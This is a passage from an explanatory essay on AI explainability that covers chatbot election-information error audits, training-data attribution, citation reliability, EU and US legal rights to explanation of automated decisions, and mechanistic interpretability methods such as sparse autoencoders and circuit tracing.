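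Nuamah and Bundy had to write that footnote themselves, because FRANK can report what its sources returned but cannot list what they left out. In a similar example about urban population, where Seychelles again had the lowest figure, a larger blanket names seven of the countries FRANK considered, followed by "etc.", so a reader cannot tell that one is missing. The error bar doesn't help either, because the population of Seychelles is not in doubt.

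The explanations do make other slips visible. One of the paper's example questions is which Asian country had the highest energy consumption in 2012. FRANK answers China, but its explanation gives a figure for 2010, which someone who saw only the answer would not have noticed.

The paper shows that a program can generate such explanations, but not that they help anyone. The test questions were chosen to show the range of what FRANK can do, and users' preferences were outside the paper's scope. FRANK also had an easier task than a chatbot, because it reads structured databases and applies operations that its designers wrote. A chatbot's developer can log each search and each page fetched, but a neural network then combines the text with whatever it learned in training, and no comparable graph exists for that step. FRANK can also use a neural network for a regression. The blanket then shows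 the figures that went in and the prediction that came out, but the network still needs its own explanation.

### Error rates in deployed chatbots

Voting rules are a useful test of chatbots because official answers exist, but the rules vary by state and county and can change between elections. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network. A summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics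 were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% of all answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface with the website's and found them similar.

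According to the nonprofit, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Because all seven systems could draw on the same web, this limits how much of the inaccuracy can be attributed to online information. The systems might have searched the web differently, favored different pages, misread good ones or relied on old training data. An error rate can't separate these causes. That requires knowing, for each wrong answer, which pages the system received and what they contained at the time. Such a record of where information came from and how the system processed it is called its provenance.

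The Washington Post's test shows how varied the causes of errors might be. Schaul and Duncan's team asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. The guides failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong, so about 41% of all the guides gave the right district. Besides the Burke County case, Google's AI Mode presented Steny Hoyer as facing a challenger although he had announced in January that he would retire, apparently because its information was out of date. Claude listed two Wyoming politicians as candidates for the US Senate when one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. The system could have used a page with a correct list of candidates and mixed up the offices. Without the answer's provenance, we can't tell whether the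 error came from the page or the network.

Other tests give higher error rates than 13.9%, partly because they count different things. In one audit, the firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). In a study described in Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026), nearly a third of the answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

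The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, but sometimes gave outdated information as current. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Chatbots also did fairly well on propaganda in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), correctly debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check information online, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

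These results are consistent with ISD's warning about data voids. A well-known false story usually has rebuttals online for a chatbot to find, but nobody publishes a fact-check on which district Burke County is in. On this evidence, old pages and local facts with little coverage cause errors more often than famous propaganda does. That may change, as Bot Mutiny notes that campaigns and influence operations already write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

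### Tracing an answer to training data

When a chatbot answers without a search, there are no fetched pages to inspect. Researchers use training-data attribution to try to find which parts of the training text contributed to an output. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers two approaches, searching for matching words and estimating influence.

OLMoTrace is an example of the first. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developers have published the training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in that data, then shows the documents that contain them. If a model gave the old registration deadline, a match might lead to an outdated page. The search is fast once someone has indexed the training text, but only the developer, or someone the developer has given the data to, can build that index.

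A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one. The method can also miss the real source. If the model learned the date from a table and stated it in its own words, there may be no long match to find.

Influence estimates address causation more directly, because they predict how the output would have changed if a document had been absent from the training data. Testing this by retraining the model without each document would take a million extra training runs for a million documents. The usual shortcut is to calculate how the trained parameters would shift if a document counted slightly less.

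Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and is trained on five web pages that list the number of days between the voter registration deadline and an election. Four pages list 10 and one lists 20. Training sets w to the value that minimizes the average squared error, which is the mean, 12. Removing the page that lists 20 would lower w by 2, to 10.

The shortcut divides the slope of the fifth page's squared error by the curvature of the average error (how fast its slope changes) and by the number of pages. At w = 12, the slope is 2 × (12 − 20) = −16 and the curvature is 2, so the result is −16 ÷ (2 × 5) = −1.6. The shortcut therefore predicts a fall of 1.6, a fifth less than the true effect.

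With thousands of pages, that gap would almost vanish. Deep networks bring worse problems, because the calculation assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface, which is often untrue for them. The calculation also uses the surface's curvature, which is recorded in a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with fifty million parameters, small by current standards, the table would have 2.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

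Several methods in the survey try to reduce this computation. TracIn avoids computing the curvature by using copies of the network saved during training. At each copy, it compares the direction in which a training document pushed the weights with the direction that would have made the answer more likely. If the two directions agree, TracIn credits the document with contributing to the answer. Datamodels come closer to retraining. Researchers train many models on random portions of the data, then fit a formula that predicts a model's output from the list of documents in its portion. TRAK approximates this with far fewer trained models.

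Even exact retraining can mislead when websites have copied an error from one another. Suppose a model simply gives the deadline found on most of its pages, and three pages have the wrong date while one has the right date. Removing any one of the wrong pages doesn't change the answer, because the other two still outnumber the correct page. Each wrong page therefore has an influence of zero, although together they are the whole cause of the error. A real language model weighs its data more smoothly, but the same problem arises whenever many sites have copied one mistake. Investigators therefore need to test groups of related documents as well as single ones.

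### What a citation shows

When an AI assistant retrieves information, the record most users see is a link beside the answer. The largest check of how well such links work in news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and that serious sourcing problems (31%) were more common than major errors of accuracy (20%). The EBU's press release (2025) adds that Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, and that the BBC's results had improved somewhat since an earlier round.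 Broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work, and the assistants have changed since 2025, so the exact percentages are a weak guide to the current products.

Later audits have looked at which sources the systems choose. The States United Democracy Center (2026), an elections nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from late 2025 and early 2026. The systems directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the text of the cited pages through an AI detector, which flagged about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be accurate. But if such a page repeats an error from another site, a reader who sees links to both may think that two independent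 sources support the claim.

Checking whether each citation supports its claim would not have caught the Burke County error, because the cited page gave the same wrong district as ChatGPT. The page's owner has since corrected it, so a voter who follows the link today will find the right district and may conclude that ChatGPT misread the page. To investigate such a case fairly, someone would need a copy of the page as it stood when the chatbot fetched it.

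*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. For those who do, a cited page is evidence for the claim if it is reliable and supports the claim, even if the model didn't use that page to reach its answer. The model might have recalled the claim from its training and then attached a page that agreed, or it might have been influenced by pages it never cited. A literature review in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval.

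When a model's answer matches a web page, the match is stronger evidence that the model used the page if the page is wrong. Suppose that, without Cronin's page, ChatGPT would have named the right district for Burke County 80% of the time and each of Georgia's 13 other districts about 1.5% of the time. Suppose also that it always repeats the district on a page it uses. If the page had been right, a matching answer would have been 1.25 times as likely with the page as without it. Because the page was wrong, a matching answer was about 65 times as likely.

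That is strong evidence under these invented figures, but it would be much weaker if both the website and ChatGPT's training data had copied the wrong district from an outdated list. OpenAI could test this by asking the question many times with the old page in the search results and many times without it, but a voter who has only the link can't.

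## To whom must a decision be defended, and what does the law ask for?

A bank can test the system that refused a loan, but the applicant cannot, just as a voter who has only a chatbot's link cannot test the chatbot. Other people may also want the refusal explained, for their own reasons.

| Who asks | Typical question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and can I dispute it? | The data used about her, what counted against her, and a way to get a review |
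| The loan officer | Should I follow this score? | The grounds for the score, and any sign that it is unreliable in this case |
| The developer | Where does the model go wrong? | Technical detail about inputs, internal features and training data |
| An auditor or court | Was this lawful, and is the bank's account true? | Records, results for many applicants, and a chance to test the model |

Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, distinguish technical "inside" explanations, which developers and other experts use to debug and validate a system, from "outside" explanations for everyone else. Outside explanations should be understandable and true to the model, and should show why something happened and how it could have turned out differently. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, investigators needed several weeks to find the root cause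 in the software. In such a case, the police, insurers and the people harmed want to know who or what was accountable, and Gilpin and colleagues accept that even a good outside explanation may not settle that.

Professionals who act on a system's output are neither clearly insiders nor clearly outsiders. A doctor may have no training in machine learning but may later have to defend a choice to follow or ignore the system's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) therefore starts from what physicians perceive as legal threats. Judges are also outsiders, but they may need the kind of explanation meant for insiders, and an expert to interpret it, to find out whether a company's account is true. This need arose in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

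### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the firm had reached that result, and her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) on what people in her position can demand.

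Her claim rested on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. It allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court had held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A scoring firm can therefore owe an explanation even when another company refused the customer.

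Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that she could not tell from this how the firm had arrived at her score. The firm added nothing, the enforcing authority in Vienna accepted that it had done enough, and CK went back to court. An expert whom the Vienna court appointed concluded that the firm should disclose at least:

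- the personal data it had used about her;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. CK had reason to be suspicious, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual profiling had led to her being refused.

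The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so Article 22 would protect them poorly without such a right. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and must let her understand which of her data were used in the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step in the calculation is concise and intelligible enough. The firm must explain the decision even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The firm would also have to explain any difference between its real profile of CK and the result it had given her.

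Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally ruled out access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

CK therefore gets a short account that she can follow, and a judge can examine the formula behind it. This division is sensible, but she must depend on someone else to catch a false account. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice confirmed that she may check her own data, but it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give her a general right to test the explanation.

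### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that can also apply when a human makes the final decision. Under Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The demand goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not to its developer.

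Only the affected person can invoke Article 86, so a loan officer who doubts a score cannot. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The annex also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

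A refused borrower may have to rely on a different law, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that Article 86 therefore does not cover credit scoring. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of how a lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. This right arises whenever automated processing is "involved", which is an easier test to meet than the GDPR's requirement that a decision be based "solely" on such processing. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

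It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules. For Annex III systems, it moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and it leaves the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026, as the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms. Article 86 has therefore applied since that date.

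A deployer could still resist a request on two grounds. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Second, under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would exempt every privately run Annex III system now in use until someone redesigns it. But the regulation's preamble justifies the delay only for the obligations in the three postponed sections, and it would be odd to leave a right in force that binds nobody. The text alone doesn't settle the point.

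### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published circulars stating that a lender could not avoid this requirement by claiming that its model was too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025.

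In late 2026, an American bank that scores applicants with a neural network must still tell a refused applicant specifically why, but the Bureau no longer has a published statement that complexity is no excuse. In the EU, the Court of Justice has ruled on that point.

Some states and cities have gone further. Colorado re-enacted its AI statute in May 2026 as SB 26-189, which will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. Under Local Law 144, employers in New York City who use software to screen candidates must give notice of it and have it audited for bias. An audit can reveal bias across many candidates, but it doesn't explain any one candidate's result.

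These laws all concern decisions about a person. If a chatbot gave a voter the wrong registration deadline, the laws would do little to help her, because nobody had made a decision about her.

### "Regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that a company can formally comply with European transparency rules and still leave the customer no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". In his account, explanation methods were created to meet developers' needs, and most borrowers cannot use what they produce, such as a numerical weight for each input. He cites research, some of it his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand passages that such methods had highlighted as important.

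Courts have sometimes asked for little more. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Górski points out that a model might give income half the weight overall and yet reject a particular applicant because of her credit history.

Górski would instead have companies justify a decision by stating the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument connecting them. Judges don't have to describe their brain activity when they explain a ruling. But a judge who relies on an expert must still give her own reasons, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same.

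This would help an applicant who wants to know whether a short employment record should count against her. But a justification written afterwards may omit what the model used. A bank could lawfully and persuasively cite her employment record when her postcode had actually lowered the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications, perhaps supported by a layer of logical rules, but acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. So someone would have to check the justification against a faithful account of the model, even if the applicant never read that account.

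*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that legal rights to explanation are weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. This is now too strong a claim about the GDPR, because an account that misdescribed what Dun & Bradstreet did would not explain the procedure "actually applied". But CK has no sure way to check whether the account she receives is accurate.

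The AI Act has no single standard of this kind either. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses a legal expert's grouping of the Act's requirements, based on criteria that include who receives the explanation and what it covers. The paper then marks faithfulness, robustness and complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each.

### What an explanation can prove about a mistake

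Even a faithful explanation may not give CK or the loan applicant enough information to overturn the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove this for several popular explanation methods.

They judge the decision by the bank's own standard. Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying, given the facts it considers, is above 80%. A refusal is wrong if the applicant's true chance is above 80%. The bank can make this mistake because its model only estimates that chance and its data about the applicant may be inaccurate.

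Suppose the bank refuses her after 24 months in her job, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her after 25. She objects that one month cannot matter. If she is right, the same decision is correct in both cases, so the bank would be wrong in one of them. But the mistake may be the approval. If her true chance of repaying is 75% either way, and the model estimates 79% at 24 months and 81% at 25, the refusal was correct because 75% is below the bank's cutoff.

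LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for cases close to hers, gives even weaker evidence. It might show that requesting a larger loan would raise her estimated chance of repaying. If larger loans actually make repayment less likely, and the formula fits closely enough, some estimate near her case must be wrong. But for the larger loan, the estimate might rise from 50% to 55% while the true chance falls from 50% to 48%. All of these are far below 80%, so the bank should still refuse both loans.

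Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision almost never changes. They assume, in the applicant's favor, that her common-sense rule is correct. They expect other methods, including mechanistic interpretability, to fall short too, but they have not proved this. They also leave discrimination out of their argument. If a counterfactual showed that the bank would have approved the applicant had she been a man, she would have strong grounds for complaint even if every estimate were accurate.

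The paper describes other evidence that could help her. She might show that the bank had the wrong data and that the model approves her with the correct data. The bank could hardly object without casting doubt on its own model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors. For instance, if the bank has recorded a namesake's debt as hers, she will find the mistake in a copy of her data, but not in a counterfactual about her length of employment. She might also offer facts the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay.

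Freiesleben and colleagues also want the bank to train many models by the same procedure and tell her how their decisions differ. Suppose 40 out of 100 would approve her and 60 would refuse. If approval is correct, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This is good evidence that the bank's data do not determine the right decision in her case, just as the four tests could not show which of networks A and B was right. It is weaker evidence against the refusal itself, because if refusal is correct, the 40 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her.

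They suggest that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence, partly because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. They acknowledge the likely objections: training many models is expensive, letting applicants query a model might expose company secrets, and someone would have to respond to every new piece of evidence.

### A modest standard

The Court of Justice asked for much less than proof that the decision was right. A bank can meet most of the Court's demand without understanding how its network works internally. It can list the data it used about the applicant. It can also change her income or length of employment and run the network again to see what would have changed the result. For the changes it tests, the results are faithful because they come from the network that refused her rather than from a simplified copy.

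Describing how the network used the data is harder, since nobody can read its principles from its weights as MYCIN's programmers could read its rules. But under the official guidelines that the Court cites, companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, not necessarily a complex explanation of the algorithm. Górski quotes a fuller list from the same guidelines, including the categories of data, why they are relevant, how the company built the profile and how it uses it to decide. A bank that knows its own procedures can write most of that down, although its reasons for using each kind of data may not match what the network learned from that data.

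Even a correct answer can become wrong as the applicant's circumstances change. The applicant who learns that two more years in the same job would have been enough will also be two years older by then. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that people assume such advice will still hold when other details change, but with a complex model it may not. A bank can reduce the problem by testing both changes together before giving the advice.

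This modest kind of answer would have been more useful to CK than "equal weighting". If Dun & Bradstreet had told her that a different address would have got her the contract, she could have checked whether the firm had her address right and asked why an address should count at all, though she could not have shown from that answer alone that the firm had misjudged her.

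## How deep into the network can an explanation go?

Running the bank's network again with a longer employment record shows how the score would change, but not how the network gets from the application to the score. To find out whether the network treats a short employment record as a sign of low income or of youth, an engineer has to look at the steps in between.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

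*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness, following earlier work by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the values inside the model, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

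Networks A and B from earlier show the difference. Suppose an engineer explains A by B's rule, the distance between the inputs. When both inputs are 1, the rule correctly predicts that A outputs 0. But it also implies that both hidden units hold 0, and in A they hold 2 and 1. Inspecting the hidden units therefore refutes the explanation, even though it matches A's output for every combination of 0s and 1s.

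The definition has to allow for some internal differences, because rescaling A's weights can change the values in its hidden units without changing any output. Researchers therefore disregard differences in the scale or order of the parts. In a large model, they also have to identify the parts, because single units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

### From activity to features

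Researchers start by running a language model on a large body of text and saving its internal state at one place, such as the output of the sixth layer, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2, a small, very old model from OpenAI, each state is a list of 768 numbers.

A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each list as a sum of a few features drawn from a much larger stock. It is itself a small network with one hidden layer. If h is the recorded state, the autoencoder computes

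z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

The numbers in z are the strengths of the features, and each column of W_out is the direction that one feature adds to the state. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real state and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the number λ. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number stays the same when a feature's strength changes slightly, so training would get no signal about which way to move.

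The layer described earlier stored the concepts P, Q and R as three directions in two units. When only Q is present, the state is (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the three directions can assign Q a strength of 1 and the others 0, which rebuilds the state exactly and leaves a loss of λ from the penalty on strength. If λ is 0.1, a strength of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss, because the squared error rises to 0.0025 while the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.095. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

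To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model summarises what they have in common. A plausible name is weak evidence that the feature matters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained networks got automatic interpretation scores similar to those for trained networks.

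A feature's name can also be too broad. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that may not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the first feature's direction. Anyone who relied on the first feature to find words starting with S would miss some of them.

### From features to a circuit

An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computes later features from them. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. A transcoder has almost the same formula as an autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe the transformation between the two.

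Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

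Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model with more readable parts. On a separate 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining any one answer.

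The researchers correct the replacement model for each prompt they study by adding the missing error at every layer and holding the attention patterns at the values the original model used. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this behavioural faithfulness, the matching output can't count as evidence that the two models follow the same steps.

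The corrected replacement can be drawn as an attribution graph, with arrows between features. An arrow's size is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second, so a feature at strength 3 with a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The total of the incoming arrows determines whether the second feature turns on. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from features still in the graph. In one example, light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

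### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of their circuits shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Features at the two numbers represent their final digits, exact values and approximate sizes. The graph then divides into parallel paths. One path combines the final 6 and the final 9 to get a sum ending in 5, while others use the approximate sizes to get a sum near 92. Together, these results support features for a sum ending in 95, which in turn support the answer.

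Ameisen and colleagues could describe the features unusually well for this task. They ran all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which problems turned each feature on, so they did not have to guess its meaning from a few passages.

The graph also contains features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model needs this intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature turned on for both sums that equal 5, that total would be positive, so the feature would also turn on for 1 + 3, which is 4, or for 2 + 4, which is 6.

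All this describes the replacement model. To find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way, the researchers have to alter its internal state and watch what happens. Barez and colleagues list three things to check:

- Necessity: does the behaviour disappear when the feature is switched off?
- Sufficiency: does switching on the feature alone produce the behaviour?
- Specificity: does the feature affect only the concept it is supposed to stand for?

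Ameisen and colleagues set features to the negative of their original values, which is a stronger change than switching them off. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the path for the last digit collapsed, but the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which would be expected if the last-digit path doubled the remaining digit, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the approximate size, but not a precise account of what the last-digit path does when half its input is missing.

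A second circuit in the same model gives better evidence of sufficiency. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The rest of the prompt was still in place, so the California features were sufficient only in that setting.

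Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the intervention method holds earlier layers at fixed values, which makes certain effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer. Over a wider set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

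Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask, so we can't infer the success rate on, say, loan applications from this estimate. The graphs also treat attention as given, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. They don't show where a circuit came from either, which is a question for training-data attribution.

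Outsiders can use the method on models whose weights are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, including for versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. But training the transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with nine billion parameters.

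### When a synonym changes the features

An explanation of how a model handles a sentence should change little when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five families of small open models. They swapped a single content word for a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

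For GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers, so about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list. This was the lowest overlap among the nine combinations of model and tool that Ladner and Althoff tested. The others ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, or about 13 to 18 shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.13, or about 5 features. Ladner and Althoff searched for changes that would disturb the features, so these results show bad cases rather than the effect of an average synonym, and a longer search might find worse ones.

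A search of this kind can show that an explanation sometimes fails, but it can't guarantee a limit on how large the failure can be. To get that guarantee, Ladner and Althoff enclose the internal states that paraphrases produce in a continuous region. They then use neural network verification software to prove a limit on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real state anywhere in that region. Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%.

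The features were still unstable. The proof guaranteed the survival of only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest, although more may survive in practice. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself is largely responsible. Its predicted next word changed after 21% of the one-word substitutions, and a faithful explanation has to change when the computation does. A dictionary synonym can also change what a sentence means.

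This is a reasonable defence of the retrained autoencoder, but it covers only part of the instability, because the next word stayed the same in the other 79% of cases. To work out how much of the instability comes from the autoencoder, one would have to measure the overlap in those cases separately and check whether the features that changed had any effect on the answer. The proofs also apply to only one layer at a time, because the software can't yet handle a whole language model.

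### Several circuits for one behaviour

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the features appear in both runs. Frequent, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Two teams could therefore examine the same model with the same tool and describe one decision in different terms.

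The sparsity penalty is one source of such differences. In the layer with P, Q and R, the state is (−1, 0) when Q and R are both present. If that combination is common, an autoencoder with room for a fourth feature might learn a direction S = (−1, 0). It could then represent the state as S at strength 1, while another autoencoder would use Q and R at strength 1 each. Both reconstruct the state exactly, but the penalty is λ for S alone and 2λ for Q and R together. Training therefore favours S, even if the next layer uses Q and R separately.

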